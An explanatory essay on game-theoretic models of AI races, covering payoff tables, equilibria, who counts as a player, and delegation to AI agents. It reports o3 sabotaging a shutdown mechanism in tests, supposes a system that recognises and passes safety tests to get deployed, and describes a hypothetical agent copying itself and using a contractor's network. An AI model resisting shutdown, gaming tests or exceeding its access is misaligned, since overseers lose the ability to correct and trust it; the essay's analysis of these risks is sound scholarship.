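# Game-theoretic models of AI: how the choice of players, payoffs, moves and information shapes the conclusions

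## What a game model contains, with a two-country AI race as the example

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which the result for each decision-maker depends on what the others do. Mathematicians and economists built most of it from the 1940s on, and biologists, political scientists and computer scientists now use it too. In debates about advanced AI, people use it to argue about whether countries or companies will cut corners to be first, whether an AI system would let its operators switch it off, whether humans and AI systems with other goals would end up in conflict, and whether AI systems would cooperate with each other. All of these arguments start with a modeller deciding who the players are, what they want, what they can do and what they can see, and those decisions often affect the conclusion more than the mathematics does.

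### The parts of a game

A *player* is a decision-maker with its own options and payoffs. Osborne and Rubinstein's *A Course in Game Theory* (1994) allows a player to be a government, a board of directors or even a flower, provided the modeller can assign it a ranking of the possible outcomes. A *move* is an option open to a player at a given point in the game. An *information set* is the set of situations that a player cannot tell apart when it has to move. A poker player cannot see the opponent's cards, so all the hands the opponent might hold fall into one information set, and the player has to bet the same way whichever hand it is.

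A *payoff* is a number for how much a player values an outcome, all things considered, rather than an amount of money. If a government cares about its reputation or about the other country's citizens, its payoffs should already reflect that. The complaint that real governments are less selfish than the model is therefore about the numbers chosen, and the modeller can answer it by changing them. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by ten, or adding a hundred to each, changes no one's choices. Because the scale is arbitrary, a 6 for one player and a 6 for another do not mean that the two are equally well off.

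*Nature* represents anything in the game that happens by chance. It has fixed probabilities and no aims, so players can't threaten it or bargain with it. When payoffs depend on chance, players compare expected payoffs, calculated by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results.

Osborne and Rubinstein define a game as a description of the players' interests and the limits on what they can do, but not of what they actually do. Predicting their actions also requires a *choice rule*, an assumption about how players decide. Under the standard rules, players know what they want and choose the best way to get it, given what they expect the others to do. Other rules have players imitate whoever did well last time, or choose with some random error.

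### The race as a table

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American policy research organisation RAND, models two countries that are both trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either a baseline path or an accelerated one, which is faster because it puts less effort into reducing risk. Neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B, the value of adopting the technology after its rival has built it. If both choose the same path, each is equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both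 countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as misuse of the technology, loss of control over it, or a conflict between great powers.

Abraham and colleagues leave these as letters. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the expected payoffs come out as follows:

- If both stay on the baseline path, each gets 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6.
- If one accelerates alone, it gets 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − c = 8 − c. The country on the baseline path gets 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 − c = 4 − c.
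- If both accelerate, each gets 6 − c.

Nature's only job here is to draw the winner, and the averaging has already absorbed it. That leaves a table with one row for each choice by Country 1 and one column for each choice by Country 2. The first number in each cell is Country 1's payoff. With a low cost, c = 1:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
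| **Country 1: accelerated** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

With a higher cost, c = 3:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

In the low-cost table, if Country 2 stays on the baseline path, Country 1 gets 7 by accelerating and 6 by not accelerating. If Country 2 accelerates, Country 1 gets 5 by accelerating and 3 by not accelerating. Accelerating is therefore a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. Country 2 faces the same payoffs, so both accelerate and get 5 each, although each would get 6 if both stayed on the baseline path. This game is a *prisoner's dilemma*, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom does better by informing on the other, though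 both would do better if both kept quiet.

In the high-cost table no choice is dominant. Holding back is best against a rival that holds back (6 against 5), and accelerating is best against a rival that accelerates (3 against 1). The usual choice rule here is *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria. A third equilibrium uses random choices: each country holds back with probability two thirds, which makes the other indifferent between holding back and accelerating. The low-cost table has only one equilibrium, mutual acceleration.

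A game like the high-cost one, where mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria and both players prefer mutual restraint, is a *coordination game*, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. A country's best choice depends on how far it trusts the other. Holding back has the higher expected payoff only if the country thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A government that thinks its rival equally likely to hold back or accelerate expects a payoff of 3.5 from holding back and 4 from accelerating. Mutual acceleration is therefore the *risk-dominant equilibrium*, the one whose action is best for a player who thinks the other equally likely to choose either action, even though both countries prefer mutual restraint.

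Osborne and Rubinstein distinguish two reasons to expect players to reach an equilibrium, which are often confused. Players may know from long experience of similar games what others will do, or they may lack that experience and work out how everyone must behave from the assumption of rationality alone. A race to AGI happens once, so players have little experience to draw on. Reasoning from rationality alone identifies a single outcome in the low-cost table, but it can't rule out either of the two equilibria in the high-cost table.

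Two more games complete the set that writers on AI races mostly use. In a *Harmony game*, each player does best to show restraint, whatever the other does. In *Deadlock*, each player does best to race, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but both prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint.

| Game | Best reply to restraint | Best reply to racing | Equilibria (random choices aside) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | race | race | both race; both would prefer mutual restraint |
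| Coordination game | hold back | race | both hold back, or both race; both prefer restraint |
| Harmony game | hold back | hold back | both hold back |
| Deadlock | race | race | both race; both prefer this to mutual restraint |

The only combination missing from the table is the game of Chicken, in which each country does best to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. With A above B, as here, the RAND model yields Harmony only if caution makes a country more likely to come first, and Deadlock only if acceleration is a net benefit to both. Abraham and colleagues consider both conditions unrealistic for AGI.

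### The race as a tree

A payoff table has no room for one country watching the other before it decides. A game tree does. Suppose Country 1 commits publicly to a path, Country 2 sees this and then picks its own, and the cost is 3:

```
Country 1
├── baseline ────── Country 2
│                   ├── baseline ────── 6, 6
│                   └── accelerated ─── 1, 5
└── accelerated ─── Country 2
                    ├── baseline ────── 5, 1
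                    └── accelerated ─── 3, 3
```

*Backward induction* solves such a tree from its end. It finds the best choice at each of the last moves, takes those choices as given, and then steps back to the moves before them (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003, *Game Theory*). If Country 1 chooses the baseline, Country 2 compares payoffs of 6 and 5 and stays on the baseline path. If Country 1 accelerates, Country 2 compares 1 with 3 and accelerates too. Country 1 can foresee both replies, so it chooses between 6 and 3 and takes the baseline path.

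A *strategy* in a tree is a complete plan, with a move for every point where the player might have to act. Country 2 has four strategies here, because it has two possible replies to each of Country 1's two openings. One is to accelerate whatever Country 1 does. If Country 1 expects that plan, its best reply is to accelerate too, and Country 2 then cannot do better by switching plans, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium. But it rests on a threat that Country 2 would not want to carry out, since accelerating after a baseline opening would give it 5 instead of 6. *Strategic and extensive games* (Osborne, 2005) gives this as the reason for a stricter rule, *subgame perfect equilibrium*, which requires each plan to be best after every possible sequence of moves as well as at the start. In this tree, only the plans found by backward induction meet that rule.

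The tree can also represent the original race, in which neither country sees the other's choice. The modeller puts Country 2's two decision points into one information set, so Country 2 has to make the same move at both. Osborne and Rubinstein point out that moves count as simultaneous whenever each player decides without knowing the other's choice, so the two governments need not decide on the same day.

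### Private information and common knowledge

So far, each country has known everything about the other except its move. Game theorists relax that assumption with a method John Harsanyi introduced in 1967. The game begins with a random draw, called a move by Nature, that gives each player a *type*, meaning its private information, such as its capability or preferences. Each player sees its own type and knows only the probabilities of the others' types. Suppose Country 1 puts the cost of acceleration at 3, while Country 2 may be a worried type that also puts it at 3 or an unworried type that puts it at 1. The unworried type accelerates whatever Country 1 does. Country 1 holds back only if it sees a better than two-thirds chance that Country 2 will too. It therefore accelerates if the chance that Country 2 is unworried is more than one in three, even if it is sure that the worried type would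 hold back.

Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A mistake at any level can change what the players do. If both governments know that the cost is 3, but Country 1 wrongly believes that Country 2 thinks it is 1, Country 1 expects Country 2 to accelerate and so accelerates itself. If Country 1 knows that Country 2 knows the cost, but wrongly believes that Country 2 thinks Country 1 is unworried, it expects Country 2 to accelerate in self-defence and again accelerates. In both cases, both countries are right about the danger itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives a range of other cases in which what people do depends on whether they have common knowledge.

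Choice rules differ in how much a country must know about its rival's thinking. In the low-cost table, a country can find its dominant strategy from its own payoffs alone. In the high-cost table, it must be confident about what its rival believes before it chooses restraint. Abraham and colleagues therefore want the United States and China to have ways to share information and verify each other's commitments, because even a shared fear of the technology would not be enough without them.

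### What the set-up settles before any calculation

Abraham and colleagues call their model "mathematically neutral", and it is neutral between high and low values of c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than (0.5 − x)(A − B), because a country then does better by accelerating than by holding back when its rival stays on the baseline path. If c is greater, the race is a coordination game. With the numbers here, the threshold is 2. The model does not establish which side of the threshold the real world is on.

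The model treats each country as a single player whose government steers its companies, so it leaves out any laboratory that would rather go slower or ministry that would rather go faster. Each country chooses once and cannot change course after seeing what its rival does, a restriction that Abraham and colleagues lift in a repeated version of the game. The model also assumes that exactly one country is certain to succeed in building AGI. "Restraint" therefore means following the baseline path, on which a country is still building AGI but with more precautions. Because neither government has the option of not building it, the table cannot support an argument for or against a halt.

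Both countries also have the same information about the risks and draw the same conclusions from it, so a government that fears extinction never faces one that thinks the fear is overblown. Abraham and colleagues list this among the model's limits, along with treating each country as a single player and assuming that success is certain.

The model also assumes that the cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and that it falls on both even when the careful country comes first. Against an accelerating rival, a country gets 4 − c by holding back and 6 − c by accelerating, so accelerating is better by 2 even if c is 1,000. No danger is large enough to make it worth being the only one to hold back, because in this model the first country to accelerate does all the damage. Abraham and colleagues mention a cost that rises when both accelerate as one of the changes that could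 alter the result.

### The world, or the world as the players see it

The obvious way to read a table like this is as a description of the world, in which c is the average harm that acceleration would actually do and anyone who gets c wrong has the wrong game. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued instead that a good model describes the situation as the decision-makers perceive it, with the factors they regard as relevant, and that these "need not necessarily represent the physical rules of the world".

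The two readings can differ greatly. Suppose acceleration costs 3 but both governments believe it costs 1. They think they are in the low-cost game, so both accelerate, each expecting a payoff of 5 but getting 3. An analyst needs the low-cost table to predict their behaviour and the high-cost table, where mutual restraint was an equilibrium worth 6 to each, to judge how well they did. On Rubinstein's reading, scientists who convinced both governments of the true cost would have changed the game, though nothing about the technology had changed.

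Abraham and colleagues use both readings. They write that perceptions of risk and reward drive the contest between the United States and China, which is Rubinstein's reading. They also offer the model as a way to separate the risks that come from the technology from those that better cooperation could remove, which only works if c describes the technology. Because they assume that both countries perceive the same thing, the two readings never visibly conflict in their report. The difference is large for a reader who wants to apply the model, because explaining the contest calls for evidence about what leaders believe, while separating the risks calls for evidence about how dangerous AGI is.

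### Why a table needs a story

The same payoff table can describe different situations. The low-cost numbers would fit two firms setting prices as well as they fit two countries in an AI race. Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer (2008), in *The roles of stories in applying game theory*, distinguish a game's formal structure, which is the table or tree, from the narrative that accompanies it, and argue that a model of a real situation needs both. The narrative identifies the players and their options. It also guides the modeller in building the structure, and much can go wrong unnoticed at that stage.

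Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer's main example is the stag hunt. Rousseau described a hunting party that could take a deer only if every man kept to his post, and remarked that any of them would run off after a passing hare. A standard textbook turns this into a game by filling in "a few details": there are two hunters, they decide at the same time, and each prefers half a stag to a hare. Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer object that these are more than details. They say the textbook only spells out a preference that was implicit in Rousseau, but distorts the situation by cutting the party to two hunters to make it tractable. They seem right. In the textbook's version, half a stag is worth 2 and a hare 1, so a hunter should stay at his post if the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. With ten hunters, the same payoffs and a hunt that fails if anyone leaves, each of the other nine would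 have to be about 93 per cent reliable. A model of AGI development makes the same kind of cut when it replaces several states and a number of companies with two countries.

The narrative also gives the reasons for using one choice rule rather than another, a point on which Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer claim to go beyond earlier writers. Two parachutists who lose each other over enemy territory have many possible meeting points, each an equilibrium if both go there. They will probably both head for the only bridge on the map, but a payoff table would not show that. In the high-cost race, the story would likewise have to supply anything that might lead two governments to expect restraint from each other, such as an earlier treaty they both kept.

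The story told about a game can also assume its conclusion. Mary Morgan, a historian of economics whose work Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer build on, had this worry about the prisoner's dilemma. Once someone has called a situation a prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection follows, so the real argument is over whether the name fits. The word "race" raises the same problem, because it implies a finish line and a prize for the winner before anyone has given a reason to think that A is much larger than B.

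Rubinstein has since moved further from treating games as descriptions. In *A ninny, an idiot and an economic theorist* (2026) he treats an economic model as a story, with the choice rule as part of the plot, and holds that it need not predict anything or pass any test. That view is hard to reconcile with using a model to guide policy, and Grüne-Yanoff and Schweinzer, who think that a game with a proper interpretation does yield testable statements, would not go so far. But the Chekhov story he reworks to make his point is a fair warning to anyone who relies on backward induction. An employer has 17 pretexts for cutting his governess's pay, each worth one rouble. Being dismissed for refusing a cut would cost her 8.5 roubles. He reasons from the end that with nine pretexts left she would refuse, because accepting all nine cuts would cost her more than dismissal. He therefore plans to stop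 after eight, and expects her to foresee this and accept those eight. She refuses the first cut, having already packed her suitcase.

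## Players: who is given a choice and who is treated as part of the environment

In the two-country race, only the two governments make choices. The companies that build the systems, every other country and the AI itself are part of the environment. A modeller can treat one of these as a player only if it has options to choose between, aims stable enough that one set of payoffs can describe them, and behaviour that depends on what it expects the other players to do.

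Even a single person may not have stable aims. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recalls that physicists during the Second World War feared an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending mankind. He later accepted a risk of up to about three in a million, and the project went ahead when the calculated risk came out slightly lower. A modeller who makes Compton a player has to choose which of these attitudes to risk to give him.

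### States, companies and leaders

Models of international races usually treat each state as one player. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), for example, models two states competing to deploy a technology that endangers both, and examines how their technical knowledge, their enmity and the trade-off between safety and performance affect the risks they take. The RAND model also treats each state as one player, on the assumption that each government steers its companies.

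Suppose that assumption fails. Each government puts the cost of acceleration at 3, but the leading company in each country bears only 1 of it, because most of the harm would fall on other people. The companies value winning as much as the governments do. If the governments choose, the high-cost table applies, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium. If the companies choose, the low-cost table applies, and both accelerate. Each government then gets 3 instead of 6. Building trust between the governments would not help, because the companies are making the choice.

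A government could try to regain the choice by fining its company for accelerating. A fine above 1 makes the company hold back if the foreign company does, and a fine above 2 makes it hold back whatever the foreign company does. The government then faces the payoffs in the high-cost table again, and it will want to impose the larger fine only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other country will hold back too. Treating the state as a single player means assuming that both governments already have such a fine, or something equally effective.

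Companies can also want more restraint than their government imposes. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) makes firms the players. According to *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the University of Chicago's summary of the work, a firm may support regulation out of self-interest, because rules that bind everyone relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A model that treats the state and its companies as one player can't show this behaviour.

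Companies have internal disagreements too. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a debate inside OpenAI over how far and how fast the race can safely go. A modeller could split the company into factions, and the factions into people, but each split adds payoffs to estimate. It seems more sensible to treat whoever makes the decision in question as the player. For a treaty that is probably a government, while for a model's release date it is a company, and sometimes its chief executive.

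### The number of competitors

In the high-cost table, holding back is the better choice only if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A country that thinks its one rival is 90% likely to hold back therefore holds back too.

The country might instead face four rivals and give each a 0.9 chance of holding back. If their choices are independent, the chance that all four hold back is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. That is just below two thirds, so the country accelerates, although it trusts each rival as much as before. If all four governments are responding to the same accident or summit, their choices will be correlated and the chance may stay close to 0.9.

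Keeping the threshold at two thirds is a simplification that decides the answer here, because adding countries also changes the payoffs. One way to set the payoffs for five countries is to assume that an accelerating country is three times as likely to come first as one on the baseline path, which matches the 75 and 25 per cent chances in the two-country race. Each country then gets 3.6 if all five hold back, while a country that accelerates alone gets about 2.4. If one rival accelerates, holding back is worse than accelerating by about 1.5, compared with 2 in the two-country race. The threshold falls to about 56 per cent, so a 66 per cent chance that everyone holds back is now enough to make restraint the better choice. The same level of trust therefore leads to racing or restraint depending on how the modeller extends the payoff table to five countries.

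Published models disagree in a similar way. In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), an early model of teams competing to build the first AI, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Polborn found that the danger is greatest with two competitors.

In Polborn's model, each of N players chooses how much freedom to give its technology. More freedom makes the technology stronger, but if any player exceeds an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The risk therefore depends only on the least cautious player. A more cautious player can match the least cautious one without adding any risk, so in equilibrium all players give their technology the same amount of freedom. That amount depends on the player who most wants to win.

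If no catastrophe happens, a player's chance of winning depends on its strength relative to the total. The gain from loosening slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is zero for a lone developer, 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. It falls beyond two players because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins against many rivals. But a larger field also shrinks each player's expected prize, so each has less to lose in a catastrophe and more reason to loosen. Polborn notes that two is the worst number only when the prize is relatively small. By his formula, three players are more dangerous than two once the keenest player values winning more than avoiding the catastrophe. A newcomer who is much keener to win than the existing players can also make things worse, whatever the number.

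The 2026 paper, which Polborn also co-wrote, finds that more firms make the race riskier. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts it towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In the University of Chicago summary, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well race and hope to win.

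The two models have opposite implications for a regulator deciding whether to let five laboratories merge into two. They differ in what makes the technology dangerous and in what a player gives up by being cautious. In the 2025 model, every player ends up with a product, the most reckless player determines the risk, and caution's only drawback is that it makes a player less competitive. The 2026 model is a race to be first, in which spending on safety directly slows a firm down. The 2026 model seems closer to how AI companies work, since researchers and computing power are scarce. But several companies do release powerful systems at about the same time, as in the 2025 model.

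Even in the 2026 model, the number of firms alone does not determine the outcome. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve outcomes in some environments, even though it adds a competitor. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

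### The AI as a risk or as a player

Most race models treat AI as a hazard that Nature controls. Polborn's introduction mentions the worry that a superintelligent AI "might decide" that it is better off without humanity, but the AI makes no decisions in his model. It appears as the unknown limit, which players exceed with some probability. The RAND model likewise includes loss of control in the cost c.

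A modeller who treats an AI system as chance can still let the probabilities depend on what the players do, for example by making disaster more likely when countries accelerate AI development. But chance can't represent a system that acts on its expectations about people. If each safety test has an even chance of catching a hidden defect, the defect escapes five independent tests about 3 per cent of the time, and more tests reduce the risk further. A system that aims to be deployed and can recognise a test may pass every one, in which case more tests would not reduce the risk.

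Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, argues that discussions of the AI race ignore the future AI as an actor. He proposes a widely endorsed public agreement that breaking a treaty on AI is unacceptable. If the superintelligence understood the agreement and shared roughly human values, it could refuse to reward the people who broke the treaty to build it, or could punish them. Governments that foresaw this would have less reason to cheat.

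In the low-cost table, the AI's punishment would work like the fine on companies. If a government expects to lose more than 2 for accelerating, holding back becomes its dominant strategy. If the government thinks there is only a 50% chance that the AI cares about the agreement, the punishment has to be greater than 4 to have the same effect.

The threat of punishment by the AI has two problems. By the time the AI can punish anyone, the race is over and punishment can no longer prevent it, so the threat can be part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium only if the AI values punishment for its own sake. Manheim expects that a system with roughly human values would understand treachery and unfairness, which makes such a preference possible but doesn't establish it. The second problem is that the AI might be loyal to its makers and indifferent to past agreements. Manheim calls building such a system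 self-defeating, because its makers could not trust it. But a government that expects its AI to obey it may be racing precisely to get an obedient AI. Manheim claims only that the agreement would shift incentives "at least marginally", which seems plausible.

There is also a good case for treating the AI as a risk rather than a player. A player needs payoffs, and nobody knows what a future system will want, whereas a modeller can try out a range of probabilities for disaster. If the AI moves last and its response depends only on who accelerated, the modeller can use backward induction to work out that response and subtract the resulting loss from the governments' payoffs. A modeller can treat Manheim's argument the same way. Once the governments have estimated how likely punishment is and how bad it would be, they are back in a two-player game with different payoffs.

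The simpler treatment is therefore reasonable when the question is whether governments will race. It fails when people and the AI each adjust to what they expect the other to do, as they may in testing, bargaining or open conflict. A modeller faces the same choice about people. In the off-switch game, the result depends partly on whether the modeller treats the human as a player or as a source of random error.

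### A causal test for players

A modeller who wants to treat an AI system as a player needs a way to tell whether it qualifies. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. By this definition, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

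Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 per cent of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. The test runs as follows:

1. The experimenter lists the variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Behind each lies a rule: how the mouse chooses, how slippery the ice is and where the cheese tends to be.
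2. The experimenter changes one rule at a time and gives the mouse a chance to learn about the change. If the cheese is now on the left 90 per cent of the time, going right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, and the mouse switches to going left.
3. The experimenter then makes the mouse's choice irrelevant, so that its position no longer depends on where it tries to go. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the cheese's location, it had been responding because of what its choice would achieve. The choice counts as a decision.
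4. To find the mouse's goal, the experimenter disconnects each result from whatever follows it. When position no longer affects getting the cheese, the mouse stops caring how slippery the ice is, so position was only a means. It still cares about the cheese when nothing further follows from getting it, so the cheese is the goal.

By the same test, a government in the race is a player if it would change course on learning that acceleration lowers its payoff by 3 instead of 1. It belongs in the environment if its programme is so entrenched that no news about payoffs would alter it.

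Whether a system counts as an agent, meaning that it would behave differently if its actions had different effects, can depend on where the experimenter draws its boundary. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent by itself. The thermostat together with its designers is one, because they would have built it differently for such a heater. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful behaviour, because the training process adapts to a changed world but the finished system generally does not. Language models complicate this, because one with fixed weights can still change its behaviour when its instructions describe different consequences.

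Where the boundary around an agent is drawn also affects safety analysis. In a common training set-up, a critic predicts rewards and an actor uses those predictions to choose actions. The test finds that these are two agents with different goals. When the same system is described in less detail, the test finds one agent, which tries to influence its reward. But a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence its reward. The method also wrongly merges a human and a robot into a single agent when they share the same payoff, even though the human knows things that the robot doesn't.

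*Discovering Agents* acknowledges that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) goes further, noting that essentially the same causal model can be written with or without separate variables for rules, and that the procedure finds an agent in one version but not the other. It also objects that the procedure is theoretical and can't be applied in practice. Both criticisms seem fair, but the procedure is still useful for checking a proposed player, because the modeller must say what change the system would respond to.

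### What counts as one AI

Passing the test does not settle how many players there are. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user who lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out several small open-source models. Three months later the FBI arrives because at least one of these systems has been using a defence contractor's network.

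One could count players by weights, the numbers that training produces and that every copy of a model shares. One could also count running instances, each with its own task and memory; personas, the characters a model adopts; or the firms that deploy the systems. *Counting (on) large language models* (Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt, 2026) argues that much of the writing on these systems assumes an answer to how they should be counted without a framework for reaching one. *The Pando Problem* compares the difficulty to that of counting Pando, a stand of aspens in Utah whose trunks are genetically identical and share one root system. It is not obvious whether a cutting planted elsewhere would still be part of Pando.

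The number of players can greatly change a result. Suppose someone thinks each of the seventeen copies has a 90 per cent chance of behaving well. The chance that all of them behave well is then about 17 per cent if they are separate players who choose independently, but 90 per cent if they are one player or always choose alike.

Arbel and colleagues, two legal scholars and a philosopher, think the number of agents should depend on their goals. In their example, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna gets the blame for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty, and the law should treat them as two agents. If each is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will happily confess to Betty's crimes, and the law should treat them as one agent and punish both.

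Game-theoretic models should distinguish players by their goals, since a player is whatever a single set of payoffs describes. This is hard to do with AI systems, which can copy themselves, work in swarms, combine models from different companies, vanish after a few minutes or have their parts replaced while they run. Two instances may act alike while pursuing different goals, and shared weights don't guarantee shared goals either. *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* describes a model that receives one kind of training for writing code and another for critiquing it. If the model can tell the two situations apart, it may be more useful to think of it as two agents.

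A little evidence exists on how models themselves draw the line. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of the model itself. Models that already resisted did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care about their copies. That is possible, but small changes of wording affect language models for many reasons, and the tests did not directly measure concern for copies.

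One proposal is to create a player by law. An "A-corp" would be a company that humans own and AI systems run, with its own property and liability for harm. Any AI needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so the systems in charge would have reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. Companies that chose badly would lose their resources and fail. Over time, the survivors would behave like single agents with coherent goals, and fines would deter them. The argument depends on badly run companies failing before they do serious damage, and on AI systems being unable to get resources outside the scheme.

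### Acting through AI agents

When people act through AI systems, the one who chooses may not be the one who cares about the result. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sorts such cases by whether one or many people delegate to one or many systems. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies the case with many people and many systems, where each person, or principal, has one AI agent. Only the agents move, but the agents and the principals have separate payoff tables.

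In an example from Sourbut and colleagues, two driverless cars each choose between a motorway and a seafront road. A car gets 6 for the motorway and 2 for the seafront, but if both take the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the seafront. The motorway is best for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3 each. If they had split up, they would have averaged 4. Sourbut and colleagues call this a failure of cooperation. If a passenger wanted the scenic route and the car took the motorway anyway, that would be a failure of control. Either failure can come from conflicting preferences or from a lack of ability.

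They prove that solving control does not guarantee the principals a good outcome. Even if every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and plays perfectly, the only equilibrium can be almost as bad for the principals as the worst possible outcome. The low-cost race is a milder case. If both governments hand the decision to perfectly obedient AI systems, both systems accelerate and each government gets a payoff of 5 instead of 6.

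Less obedient agents could serve their governments better. Suppose both systems put the cost of acceleration at 3, although their governments put it at 1. The systems are then in the high-cost game, and if they trust each other they hold back, which gives each government 6. But each government might be tempted to replace its system with an obedient one. If it does so secretly, it gets 7. If the other system can see the replacement, that system accelerates in response, and the government that made the switch gets only 5. Sourbut and colleagues leave out this contest over which agent to appoint, and they assume that the humans delegate completely and never step in.

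## Payoffs: when an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma and when it is not

The low-cost and high-cost versions of the two-country race differ only in the cost of acceleration, yet one is a prisoner's dilemma and the other a coordination game. Commentators disagree about which of these the real race resembles. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, says the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma in military AI, since both would be safer if they held back but each accelerates to avoid falling victim to the other. Babic and Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt, which is a coordination game.

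Capri's reason fits both games, because in either one a country does best to accelerate if its rival does. The games differ only in what a country would do if it were sure its rival would hold back, and in a prisoner's dilemma it would still accelerate.

### What the numbers measure

Some conclusions depend only on the order of the payoffs. The players' rankings of the four outcomes determine whether either player has a dominant strategy and, leaving random choices aside, which outcomes are equilibria. In the high-cost table, a country ranks mutual restraint first (6), then accelerating alone (5), mutual acceleration (3) and holding back alone (1). If the cost c rises from 3 to 10, those payoffs become 6, −2, −4 and −6, but the ranking stays the same, so this is still a coordination game.

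The size of the payoffs matters once a country is unsure what its rival will do. With c = 3, it should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too, but with c = 10 it needs to be only 20 per cent sure. Size also matters whenever chance affects the result. Each payoff in the race is an average over who comes first, so a modeller who knows only that a government prefers winning to losing, and losing to catastrophe, can't tell which game the government is in.

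The payoffs also depend on whose values they represent. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example involving artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of an ASI if it builds one. If it doesn't build one, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will. A government that cares only about the survival of its own state might consider Chinese domination as bad as human extinction. It would then build, because building carries the lower risk of the worst outcome.

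For humanity as a whole, domination by one country is less bad than extinction. If a Chinese ASI also had a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, the chance of extinction would be 2 per cent if the United States held back and 10 per cent if it built first. Holding back would therefore be better for humanity, even though building first would be better for the United States.

### The threshold in the RAND model

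Abraham and colleagues' condition for a prisoner's dilemma comes from comparing what a country gains by accelerating with the harm it adds. Against a rival on the baseline path, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Against an accelerating rival, it raises the chance from x to 0.5. The increase is 0.5 − x both times. Coming first is worth A − B more than coming second, so the gain is

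g = (0.5 − x)(A − B) = 0.25 × 8 = 2.

The harm that accelerating adds depends on what the rival does. If the rival is on the baseline path, accelerating causes a harm of c that neither country would otherwise have suffered, so the net gain is g − c. If the rival is already accelerating, both countries suffer c anyway, so the net gain is g.

Since g is positive, accelerating is the best reply to acceleration, so mutual acceleration is always an equilibrium. Since c is positive, both countries prefer mutual restraint to mutual acceleration. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if g − c is positive and a coordination game if it is negative.

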